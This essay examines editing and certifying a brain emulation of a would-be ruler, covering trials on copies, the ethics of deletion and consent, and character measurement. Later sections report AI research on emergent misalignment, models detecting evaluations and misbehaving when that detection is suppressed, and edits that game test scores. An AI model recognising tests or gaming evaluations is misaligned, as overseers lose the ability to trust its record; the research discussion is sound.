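Suppose the laboratory noticed that the administrator enjoys making people back down, and offered to weaken that pleasure. This would address a danger that editing her temper would not, because someone can dominate people calmly. The nucleus accumbens would be an obvious target. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* describes studies in which damaging this region lowered animals' social rank, and temporarily suppressing it made rats less dominant. But the region is also central to pleasure, motivation and learning from reward in general.

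The edit would first put the emulation's ambition at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a budget dispute is worth 10 to her: 6 for knowing that the hospitals will get their money and 4 for watching the finance minister give in. The effort of fighting counts 7 against that. If the edit halved only her pleasure in watching him give in, winning would be worth 8, and she would still fight for the hospitals. If the editor could not separate the two pleasures and halved both, winning would be worth 5, and she would not fight.

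She would not give up immediately, because she would still expect 10. With α at 0.1, her expectation would fall a little after each victory and drop below 7 only after the ninth. She would seem as determined as ever through nine disputes, then let the finance minister cut the hospitals' budget. Reversing the edit at that point might not help, because she would have stopped fighting and so would never discover that winning felt good again.

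The effect on grief is harder to predict. The accumbens is also one of the places where oxytocin affects how attached voles are to their partners, and Berendzen and Manoli note that separated mates show signs of anxiety and stress. Voles are only a rough guide to human grief, but if it depends on some of the same circuits, broadly reducing their activity might leave the administrator missing her late husband less. She might welcome that or be appalled by it. It could also make her a worse ruler, if missing him had taught her what an epidemic does to a family. Or the edit might leave her grief intact but take away the satisfaction in her work that had made it bearable.

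She might also lose much of her humour. Teasing often involves a small victory over someone, and people laugh when a pompous person is put in his place. Without that pleasure she might stop making jokes that humiliated junior staff, which would be an improvement. But she might also stop making the dry remarks that used to end a tense meeting, or fail to see why the public enjoys cartoons of her. This is a guess based on how jokes work, not on brain experiments.

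To reduce the guesswork, the laboratory could first record her brain when a rival backed down, when a hospital opened on time, when she looked at her husband's photograph and when a friend teased her. If the same cells responded in the same way each time, turning them down would be the wrong edit. The laboratory would have to look for connections that were active only when a rival backed down, or try to teach her to enjoy that less.

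### Evidence from artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are the only complex minds, or mind-like systems, that anyone can now edit completely. Bradley and Saad discuss emulations and near-term AI systems together because developers might shape the goals of both in similar ways. In their story, automatic changes to Emma's parameters remove each unwanted pattern and leave the desirable features of her mind intact. Research on language models suggests that this is partly realistic. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues had models answer questions while showing a trait, such as malice or flattery, and again while avoiding it. They calculated the average difference in the models' internal activity, then added it to strengthen the trait or subtracted it to weaken the trait. Subtracting it from a finished model also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.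 In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues avoided most of this loss by intervening only when a model's activity left its normal range, and they cut harmful answers by roughly half.

Training on a narrow task can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study that *Nature* published in revised form in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the apparent motive mattered as well as the code. A language model has no hormones, and its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot show how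 a brain would adapt to an edit. It also acquires its character from text and further training, not from living a life. But Betley's team found the same effect in smaller models, including some to which they had complete access, and that access did not keep the change narrow. If the laboratory trained the administrator to be merciless towards tax cheats, it should also check whether she treats her friends differently.

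## Testing edits on copies of the person

Nobody could predict from the administrator's wiring alone how an edit would change her, so the laboratory would have to try it on test copies, started from a saved state for that purpose. Shulman described such experiments on a very large scale, mainly as a way to make emulated workers more productive. An experimenter would train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Experimenters could search for useful changes to the software in the same way. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he considered it essential to be able to delete the failures because the next experiments would need their computing power.

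He also warned that some successful changes might depend on quirks of the person tested. So even if the laboratory perfected the edit on copies of someone else, it would still have to test the edit on copies of the administrator.

### From saved state to comparison

The laboratory would first save the administrator's state. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects that emulations could afford to store a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, so the laboratory would have many moments to choose from. A bad temper is less likely to show in a state saved after a good night's sleep, so the laboratory should also test one saved at the end of a bad week.

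Next, the laboratory would start copies from each state, edit half of them before they woke, and put them all through the same situations. A minister might contradict the copy in front of her staff, or an auditor might bring her evidence against an old friend. The people judging the copies' decisions should not know which ones had the edit. The laboratory would then compare the two groups and decide whether to keep each copy running, archive it (stop it and store its state) or delete it.

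Someone would have to play the minister in the test. In 2016 Hanson thought intelligent artificial characters would usually be too expensive to put in virtual worlds. Language models have since made such characters much cheaper, but a copy who had known the minister for twenty years might notice the imitation. If other emulations played the parts, they would be subjects of the experiment too.

### How many copies a trial needs

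Copies of one saved state start out the same, but they can still behave differently by chance. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, explains that to prevent this, the copies' surroundings would have to match exactly and any random numbers would have to come from the same prepared list. The laboratory would then learn no more from a thousand runs than from the first. To learn how the administrator usually behaves, the laboratory has to vary the random numbers or the details of each situation, and then some copies will do better than others through luck.

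Suppose that unedited copies choose decently 90 percent of the time and the edit would raise this to 93 percent. If each copy makes one choice, the number of copies the laboratory needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is 0.90 and q is 0.93. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 1,350 copies in each group, or 2,700 in all.

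The laboratory could use fewer copies by comparing matched pairs, in which an edited and an unedited copy face the same situation with the same random numbers. If the edit turned a bad choice into a good one in 5 percent of pairs and a good choice into a bad one in 2 percent, about 610 pairs would be enough. The reduction would be smaller if chaos made the paired copies diverge before they chose.

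Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If none of the 1,350 edited copies gave some terrible order, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 450 would give it. A ruler who made thousands of decisions a day could make 450 in a morning.

Testing many edits also produces false positives. If the laboratory tested 1,000 useless edits at the 5 percent level, about 50 would seem to have an effect, and about 25 of those would look like improvements. If ten of the 1,000 edits really did raise decent choices to 93 percent, the laboratory would expect to find eight of them, along with about 25 flukes. It would then need to retest all the apparent improvements on new copies, in situations that none of the earlier copies had faced. About six of the eight good edits would pass again, and probably no more than one of the flukes. The second test would also give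 a more accurate estimate of how much each edit helps, because chance usually inflates the first results of the edits that pass.

Short trials also miss slow effects. The zebra finches with silenced neurons sang almost normally for a day or two before their song deteriorated, and a ruler's loss of ambition might take years to show. Longer trials would not delay the region much if the copies ran at full speed, but every copy would have to live through those years.

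| Trial | Number of copies | Total time the copies would live through |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, one day per copy | 2,700 | 7 years |
| 1,000 edits, one day per copy | 1.35 million | 3,700 years |
| One edit, ten years per copy | 2,700 | 27,000 years |
| 1,000 edits, ten years per copy | 1.35 million | 13.5 million years |

The trials of 1,000 edits in this table compare every edit with the same unedited group, and none of the figures include second tests.

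### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad's story about Emma also involves millions of years of testing. In the 2030s, AI systems cause a series of catastrophes, and governments ban the development of more advanced ones, but the ban does not cover emulation. By 2080, a non-profit company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and begins work on Emma. OpenMind has scanned the brains of thousands of high-achieving volunteers, and many of Emma's settings start as averages across them, so her mind is barely coherent at first. After the equivalent of several million years, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic, and plausibly already has emotions. Another million years or so of trial and error make her coherent.

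OpenMind then secretly puts her in situations where her aims conflict with humanity's interests. It often makes her believe she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. The company erases her memory when she chooses badly, and regularly does so even when she behaves well, in case she has begun to form a plan. Because she works less well when tired, it also keeps returning her to states in which she was fresh. For many office tasks, she is most productive if she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

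Once Emma behaves well in ordinary circumstances, OpenMind puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, and alters her until her goals mostly survive them. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values. While she starts limited work for customers, the company places copies of her in sealed virtual worlds and tests whether they would conspire together. This takes about ten billion subjective years. OpenMind then releases her for general use, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

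Bradley and Saad put many wrongs into one life because each could easily happen to somebody. They do not predict that a typical emulation will have a life like this. The administrator volunteered, her copies would start out sane, and the laboratory wants to change only a few traits. Even so, at least five of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad list could occur in her trials.

### Possible defences of the trials

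Wrongful creation comes first in Bradley and Saad's list. OpenMind makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her and that the harm will not be mainly for her benefit. Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not justify this by saying that her life is good on balance and that she would not otherwise have existed, even if it gave her enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. They use the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a man who steals $1,000 from a colleague and cannot justify the theft by pointing out that he once supported a large pay rise for her. A benefit to one person also cannot make up for a wrong to another. If a bad edit left a test copy terrified for the only week of her life, the eventual ruler's happiness would not compensate her.

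Destroying the copies is hard to justify as self-defence. Emma threatens nobody in her early stages, and later she is dangerous only because OpenMind made her. Bradley and Saad compare deleting her at that point to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused. They think OpenMind's best defence is that its other harms have made Emma's life worse than deletion, but OpenMind would have to admit those harms to use it. In the administrator's trials, this defence would cover only badly damaged copies. The 1,350 unedited copies would be as healthy as she was, so deleting them would not be merciful.

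To prevent suffering, the laboratory could watch for brain states that correspond to pain. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would protect Emma, because her brain spends so long in states that no human has been in, and because OpenMind has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. The method should work better on the administrator's copies, at least those with mild edits. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. However, a copy that nothing could hurt would be of little use for testing a person's temper.

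Deceiving the copies is harder to avoid, because a copy who knows she is in a laboratory may behave well only until she leaves it. The administrator could give permission for the deception before she is copied. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend occasional time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He thinks they will therefore suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens, and will be especially loyal and reliable then. But the administrator's copies would also remember giving permission, so they might behave better in the trial than she would in office.

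OpenMind also brainwashes Emma. For instance, when she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. Its defenders might want to shape her to welcome her treatment, like Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that joyfully dives into the sun to gather data. Bradley and Saad find even Sun Probe morally doubtful. They add that nobody could build Emma with suitable values from the start, so the company would have to brainwash her to make her content. Helping the administrator control outbursts she regrets is very different. But the laboratory could get a result similar to brainwashing without changing any beliefs. If some copies decided that the trials were wrong, and the staff counted this as a sign of a failed edit, only copies who approved would be left.

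The assembly could argue that harming some copies is better than letting a bad-tempered ruler harm millions of people. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments because people have used them to excuse many atrocities against outsiders. The argument is particularly weak here because the assembly could avoid the danger by not giving her power.

The problem also remains if we doubt that the copies have experiences. Bradley and Saad think that, on current evidence, it is unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. Even at 1 percent, a ten-year trial of a single edit would have the same expected moral weight as 270 years of experiments on people.

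### Whether deletion is killing

Suppose a test copy of an administrator wakes at nine and makes decisions until five, when the laboratory deletes her and starts another copy from the state in which she woke. On one view, psychological continuity is what matters in survival, meaning that somebody goes on having one's memories, intentions and character. On this view, the administrator has lost only a day. Shulman compares this to waking up with no memory of a night's carousing, and Hanson thinks emulations would regard a short-lived copy as a part of themselves they had chosen not to remember. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops experience and identity, and that an emulation restored from a backup undergoes only a "partial death".

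The loss from deleting a copy grows as she diverges from the others. After a day she has little that they lack, but after ten years she has opinions, skills and perhaps friendships of her own. Time is only a rough guide to divergence. Being told falsely that her sister had died might change a copy more in an hour than a month of budget meetings would, and an edited copy differs from the others from the start. If she came to value the patience an edit gave her, restarting the unedited version would not bring back the person who valued it.

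Kent uses "replication futility" for the view that repeating exactly the same life adds no value. He argues that anyone who accepts it should say almost the same about lives that differ only trivially, as when one spot in the visual field briefly changes shade. If he is right, stopping one of two identical runs might lose nothing, and the same pain in both might count only once. But this would hardly help the laboratory, because it learns nothing from a trial unless the copies behave differently, and counting them as one life becomes less convincing the more they differ.

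Others would say that each copy is a separate person as soon as she starts running, which is how Bradley and Saad describe the deleted Emmas. A test copy deleted at five o'clock loses the evening she had planned, and another copy's evening would be no more use to her than an identical twin's. On this view, a shorter trial reduces what she might suffer before deletion but does not make the deletion itself less bad, because a copy deleted after one day loses every later year she could have had.

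The disagreement remains even under a compromise position. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who argues that personal identity can branch into several copies, each with a consciousness continuous with the original's. On this view, the administrator would survive in the remaining branches if one copy were deleted. But the deleted copy would have been just as truly her, so it is harder to regard it as laboratory material.

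### Whether her promise binds the copies

Before the laboratory saves her state, the administrator might agree to let it delete the test copies. Each copy would wake up remembering that she had agreed. If psychological continuity is enough to make a copy the same person, the promise was her own. But medical researchers normally let volunteers withdraw after signing a consent form, because people can't always tell beforehand how an experiment will feel. The copy has also learned since the agreement that she is one of those who will not go on to govern. And if the copies are separate people, the administrator had no right to consent to deletion on their behalf.

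Existing law does not settle how copying a person affects their legal commitments. Sandberg asked whether a contract would bind both copies if somebody copied one of the parties, and asked the same about marriages. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that adults often choose to put their lives in other people's hands, for example by boarding a plane. An emulation, however, cannot choose whether to be created.

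The assembly could look for a candidate who does not mind deletion. Slate Star Codex's review of Hanson's book remarks that it hardly matters whether this attitude is correct, since the emulations who hold it will be the ones who volunteer. But it may be a bad attitude in a ruler. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where either could destroy the other but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but emulations who were used to deletion and could soon replace their losses would see it as routine. A ruler who thought like that might take risks that her biological subjects could not survive.

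To find out what the copies think, the laboratory could wake a single unedited copy, tell her everything about the trial and ask whether she still agreed. If she refused, the others would very probably refuse too, so the trial should not go ahead, and the laboratory would owe her a life outside it. If she accepted, that would be good evidence that the others would too, but it would not replace their own consent. Bradley and Saad point out that someone who agrees at one time may not agree later. They also want stronger evidence of consent when someone is harmed mainly for other people's benefit, as in donating a kidney to a stranger.

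Staff would have to get each copy's consent before editing her, because an edit that made her more agreeable might itself cause her to agree. They would also have to let her withdraw later and count every withdrawal as a result of the trial. If they left withdrawals out and the edit made copies more compliant, the angriest unedited copies would drop out of the comparison, and the edit would look less effective than it was. Secrecy makes consent harder, because a copy can agree to be deceived in general but cannot give informed consent to a particular deception without spoiling the test.

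### Trials that cost the copies less

The laboratory could first try edits on a partial model, such as the circuits that respond to an insult. This could rule out edits that had no effect or caused something like a seizure, without putting a whole copy through them. The laboratory could not learn from this how the administrator would treat a critic. No one knows how much of a brain can run before it has experiences. Sandberg recommends assuming that emulated animals may feel as much as real ones, and a model containing most of a human brain deserves at least as much caution.

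For the edits that remained, the best design would depend on what deletion does. If it costs only recent memories, the laboratory should prefer many brief runs, even though they miss slow effects. If it kills somebody, the laboratory should start as few copies as possible and have each make many decisions. A single copy's decisions will resemble one another slightly, because one bad morning can spoil several of them. The total number of decisions therefore has to increase by a factor of

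1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of decisions each copy makes and r is the correlation between them. With 100 decisions per copy and r at 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 27 copies in each group could replace 1,350. The value of r is a guess, but it should be low at first, since the copies start out the same.

Archiving a copy instead of deleting her makes it possible to restart her later. This matters little if nobody intends to do so, and Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. Sandberg thinks people may have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations, and is unsure whether it is acceptable to store them while trying to make a better version. Archives also create a security risk. Hanson expects emulations to fear having their minds stolen. A rival region that stole one of the administrator's copies could test thousands of ways to provoke or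 persuade her.

Retirement would let the copies go on living. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. If so, all 54 copies could live at human speed on about a twentieth of the computing power that the administrator would use at 1,000 times that speed. The 1.35 million copies from a trial of 1,000 edits would need only about a third more power than she would if they ran at a thousandth of human speed. In an example from Slate Star Codex, interest pays for this slow retirement. If a year at human speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, which is the interest on $10 at 1 percent. A copy retired at that speed would experience about one week every twenty years, and a war could end her life after what felt like a few minutes.

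At these prices, deleting the copies would save the laboratory little, and if deleting a copy amounts to killing a person, the laboratory would have killed dozens or thousands. For a small trial, retiring the copies and running them at human speed is the better choice, although the region would have to decide whether each copy could vote or claim a share of the administrator's property.

The copies would also need protection from whoever ran their computers. Chomanski counts a person as vulnerable if she needs something to live well, can get it from only one party, and that party is free to withhold it. A retired copy would be vulnerable in this way if her only source of computing power were the laboratory that had once planned to delete her. He argues that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. The assembly could therefore set aside money for the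 copies before the trial and let them move between independent hosts.

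## Measuring whether the edited mind can be trusted

Trials on copies could show that an edit makes the administrator behave better than before, but the assembly would also need to know whether she now behaves well enough to govern. It would have to decide this through certification, a formal judgement that an edited mind is safe enough to hold a stated power. Certification can be no better than the measure of character it relies on. A good measure is reliable, meaning that she would get much the same score next week if she had not changed. It also correlates with other measures of the same trait. Most importantly, it predicts conduct that matters, which for a ruler includes what she does to people who cannot stop her.

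### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and reported the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one kind of test, the researchers secretly recorded the children's exam answers, then had the children mark their own papers with an answer key to see who would change an answer.

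Children behaved consistently when the same situation recurred. Copying from the answer key on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.79 with copying on a similar test several months later. But the average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, so a child who copied answers might well be honest in a game.

Combining many kinds of test gives a steadier score. If r is the average correlation between two kinds of test, the average score on k kinds should correlate with the average on k other kinds by

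R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and ten kinds of test, R is 0.75. An overall honesty score can therefore be fairly reliable even though each test alone is a poor guide.

The assembly, however, wants to predict how the administrator would behave in one new kind of situation, having supreme power. The correlation between an average over k kinds of test and behaviour in one new kind is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

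which is 0.42 for ten kinds and never rises above 0.48, however many the laboratory adds. Even that assumes that supreme power resembles the tests as much as they resemble one another.

### Whether stable character exists

The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed results of this sort in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that measures of a trait seldom correlated above 0.30 with behaviour in a particular situation. Around 2000 the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the same kind of evidence against the idea that most people have virtues or vices. By virtues and vices they meant global traits, which a person shows both repeatedly in one kind of situation and across many different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out their argument.

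Harman and Doris relied heavily on experiments about helping and harming. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7 percent of those sitting beside a stranger who ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 65 percent of people obeyed instructions to give what they believed were lethal electric shocks. Harman and Doris argued that truly compassionate people would not let such details decide whether they helped somebody.

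Critics have questioned whether laboratory emergencies are typical. Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera recordings of 219 incidents of public aggression in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of the incidents, although most people present did not. Other philosophers reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Doris accepts that a few people may be virtuous, and the assembly needs only one. But it would have to distinguish her from people who merely seem virtuous, which is harder when virtuous people are rarer.

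The psychologist William Fleeson argues that both sides are partly right. In a 2001 paper, he had students report several times a day how they were behaving. Each student's behaviour varied widely from hour to hour, but their average in one week closely matched their average in another. Kathryn Bollich and colleagues found similar stability in moral conduct in *Eavesdropping on Character* (2016). Their 186 participants wore recorders that captured snatches of daily life over one or two weekends. Differences between participants in behaviour such as showing sympathy or gratitude were about as stable as differences in their use of ordinary words like prepositions.

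Stable averages are more reassuring in a colleague than in a ruler, because a ruler's single order to shoot protesters could outweigh years of kindness. Doris also accepts that people have local traits, which hold only in narrow circumstances. The administrator may have been reliably honest about hospital accounts that auditors were going to read, but we cannot tell from her thirty-year record whether she would be honest in other situations.

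### Questionnaires

Among questionnaires, the best-supported predictor of cheating is the honesty-humility scale, part of the HEXACO personality test. The scale covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. One item is whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if nobody could catch them.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, combined 16 studies with 5,002 responses. Participants tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and won money, usually about five euros, if they reported the right result. Nobody could prove that any one person had lied, but the researchers could estimate how many had. If p is the chance of really winning and d is the proportion of people prepared to lie, the proportion who report a win is

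d + (1 − d)p

If a quarter of people should win and half say they did, d, the estimated share of people who would lie about losing, is one third. Across the studies, the estimate was about 26 percent. The estimated chance of lying was 38 percent for people one standard deviation below the average on honesty-humility and 15 percent for people one standard deviation above it. The link between honesty-humility and lying held when participants had filled in the questionnaire at least two weeks earlier.

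This is a strong result by the standards of personality research, although a smaller experiment did not clearly reproduce it. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* found that people who chose to cheat scored 3.18 on honesty-humility and those who played fairly scored 3.30, a difference that chance could explain. Heck and colleagues' much larger sample deserves more weight. But 15 percent is a high rate of lying among people who score well, and the stakes were small, about the price of a sandwich.

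In *Does everyone have a price?* (2017), Hilbig and Thielmann raised the offer to more than €100. Some people cheated more as the offer rose, some cheated less, some cheated for almost any sum and some never cheated. A candidate who was honest about five euros could belong to the group that cheats more as the stakes rise, and nobody can test her with a bribe worth as much as control of a country.

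Other questionnaires that look useful may not be. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) measured dishonesty twice, about five weeks apart, in 1,916 people. So-called dark traits, which share a readiness to put oneself first at other people's expense, predicted dishonesty. "Lie scales", questions meant to expose people who describe themselves too favourably, did not predict it, and neither did self-control. So an edit that helped the administrator control her temper would give no reason to expect her to be more honest.

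A ruler may also lie for other people's benefit. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, even people in the top tenth for honesty-humility reported slightly more fours than chance would produce in a die game where a four gave both players equal pay. *Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen*, a summary of related research on the website of the German science funder DFG, reports that honesty-humility predicted less lying in every situation studied except one, in which the lie helped people in need. The administrator might score very highly on this trait and still falsify epidemic figures to prevent a panic.

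### People who know the candidate

Friends and colleagues see far more of a person than any questionnaire can cover. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 2014) compared 173 people's ratings of themselves on 41 statements about their morals with ratings of them by 493 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances. For overall moral character, the correlation was 0.36 between people's own ratings and somebody else's, and 0.24 between two other people's ratings of the same person. The researchers took this as evidence that character is real, since the raters were apparently responding to something in the person. How much the raters liked the person hardly affected the result.

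Outside raters agreed most about temperance, meaning restraint over things like food and spending, where the correlation between two raters was 0.35. For honesty it was 0.09, close to no agreement. That makes sense, because friends can see someone overeat but usually can't see a successful lie. This is a problem for the assembly, which would care much more about a ruler's honesty than her temperance. Overall, outside raters of community members agreed much more (0.36) than those of students (0.08), perhaps because they had known the person longer. If so, the administrator's old colleagues might do better than average.

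Ratings also partly reflect the rater. According to *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, people who knew each other well judged honesty-humility and proneness to guilt with reasonable accuracy, but tended to assume that the other person was like them. Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, therefore separate what a person and her acquaintances agree on from her private view of herself and from her reputation. An edit could improve any one of these alone. If the administrator came to think of herself as fair, her questionnaire score would rise even if her ministers noticed no difference.

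Professional assessors commonly measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as glibness and lack of remorse. North American researchers usually take 30 points as the threshold for psychopathy. In 2008 Anne-Marie Leistico and colleagues combined 95 studies with 15,826 participants and found that higher scores were associated with more antisocial conduct (d = 0.55). The checklist can help to identify dangerous prisoners, but it could show little improvement in the administrator, who would almost certainly have scored near the bottom before any edit.

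Scores also depend on who hires the assessor. Daniel Murrie and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same offenders' files with the checklist and another instrument. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who believed the defence had. An assessor paid by the laboratory might similarly be too quick to conclude that the edit had worked.

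### Games with money

Economic games measure people's behavior rather than others' opinions of them. In *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018) had 184 people divide 100 units of money with a series of strangers, who could sometimes pay to punish a stingy offer. Twenty-five people were reasonably generous even when nobody could punish them. Another 105 gave about 43 units under threat of punishment and about 2 without it. The remaining 54 gave less than a fair share in both conditions.

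In the games with punishment, 130 people looked fair, but 81 percent of them gave almost nothing once the threat was gone. Questionnaires on Machiavellianism and five major personality traits did not distinguish the groups. The administrator's supervised trials would all resemble the games with punishment.

Games also predict everyday behaviour poorly. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared how people played several games with how they behaved outside the laboratory and with their own reports of past behaviour, and found little connection. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between games and real behaviour was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between people.

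A more realistic game predicts behaviour better, within limits. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, made a sharing game progressively more like a charity collection. The recipient was somebody in real need, players had earned the money they were dividing, and they met another person face to face. These changes made the game much better at predicting which players would give to a charity collector they later met while crossing a square, but no better at predicting which would follow an emailed link about volunteering. The laboratory could likewise build a good test of how the administrator divides a hospital budget, but the test might be a poor predictor of how she would command the police.

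### Tests the candidate can recognise

No test can give the administrator supreme power, because her power is not supreme while the laboratory can switch her off. If the laboratory loses that ability during a trial, it has already handed power over to her.

A clever mind may also realize that it is being tested. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to invent a whole region's news, gossip and weather without inconsistencies. Running at full speed, the mind would have hours to look for mistakes while a pretend minister answered a single question. It might ask an old colleague about something only the two of them knew, or notice that every crisis involved a temptation. If it did realize, a good record would show only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is watching.

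If she could never be sure whether she was being tested, she would have a reason to behave well in office too. That reason would weaken as her power grew, because a ruler who controlled the laboratory could inspect its computers and read its plans for trials.

AI developers already have this problem, because their models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models material from both tests and real use. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The same year, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat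 more often in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangers harder to find before release.

An edit chosen for its score may also improve only the score. Suppose assessors judge the administrator's temper by her voice and face. An edit that flattened her expression would score as well as one that made her patient. Repeating the trial on new copies would rule out lucky results but not this edit, which would fool the assessors every time. The assembly could keep some measures secret from the laboratory, such as private ratings by her old friends, so that nobody could use them to choose edits. Those measures would also lose much of their value once the laboratory learned the results and adjusted the edit to suit them.

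### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the assembly decides what counts as a failure, such as taking a bribe or punishing a critic, and the edited administrator goes through 10,000 independent tests without one. If her true failure rate is f, the chance of a clean record in n tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If she passed all n tests, the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests this is 3 in 10,000, so the assembly could be 95 percent confident only that her failure rate was no higher than that. At that rate she would fail about 300 times in a million decisions. If she made 3,000 decisions in each day of her own time, she would make a million in about eight hours of the region's time. To lower the limit to one failure in a million decisions, the laboratory would need about three million clean tests.

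This calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the staff wrote 100 basic stories and made 100 versions of each by changing names and sums of money. If a copy who resists a builder's bribe in one version always resists it in the other 99, the laboratory has really run only 100 tests. The limit rises to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures in a million decisions. And if every test has the same flaw, such as letting her tell that the power is not real, even three million tests without a failure would leave her failure rate with real power unknown.

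### How many of those who pass are safe

A clean record is also more convincing if most edits are safe to begin with. Suppose a laboratory edits 10,000 minds, each in a different way, and one in ten is safe. Its test passes 99 percent of safe minds and 5 percent of unsafe ones, so 990 of the 1,000 safe minds pass, along with 450 of the 9,000 unsafe ones. Only about 69 percent of the minds that pass are safe, and an assembly that appointed one of them as ruler would have almost a one in three chance of choosing an unsafe one.

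The proportion of passing minds that are safe depends heavily on the proportion of all edits that are safe. If half of all edits were safe, 95 percent of the minds that passed would be safe, but if only one in a hundred were, only 17 percent would be. Nobody knows the real proportion of safe edits, though Shulman expected most experimental changes to do harm.

A second test with the same accuracy would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first test's. But suppose half of the unsafe minds that passed the first test did so because they recognized it, and they could recognize the second one too. Those 225 minds would pass again, along with about 11 of the other 225.

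| Tests passed | Safe minds remaining | Unsafe minds remaining | Proportion safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 980 | 23 | 98% |
| Two, with a shared flaw | 980 | 236 | 81% |

A third or fourth test with the same flaw would leave the proportion at about 81 percent. The assembly would learn more from a different kind of evidence, even a fairly inaccurate kind, as long as being good at recognizing tests gave a mind no special advantage in it.

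### Reading the emulation's internal states

Looking inside the emulation might supply that evidence. Shulman thought that staff could get a clear picture of copies' loyalties by combining exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations with direct observation of the software. Two copies of the administrator might turn down the same bribe, one because she thinks bribery is wrong and the other because she suspects that an auditor is listening. They would behave identically, but the activity in their simulated brains should differ. If the laboratory could recognize suspicion, it could discard every test in which a copy had guessed that she was being tested.

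Evidence from living brains is still far from showing whether a particular mind can be trusted. Gianotti and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity while people rested, and found that those who shared without any threat of punishment seemed to have a more active right temporoparietal junction than the other groups. But the analysis was exploratory, and the correlation between this activity and the amount people shared had a magnitude of only 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in sharing. If the groups overlap that much, an average difference between them is useless for certifying one person.

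An emulation would give the laboratory far better recordings than a biological brain, but staff would still have to interpret them. To learn how, they would need cases in which they already knew the truth. They could offer bribes to copies who had agreed to such trials, then look for patterns that separated those who accepted from those who refused. Before relying on these patterns, they would have to test them on new copies and new temptations, without knowing in advance which copies had given in.

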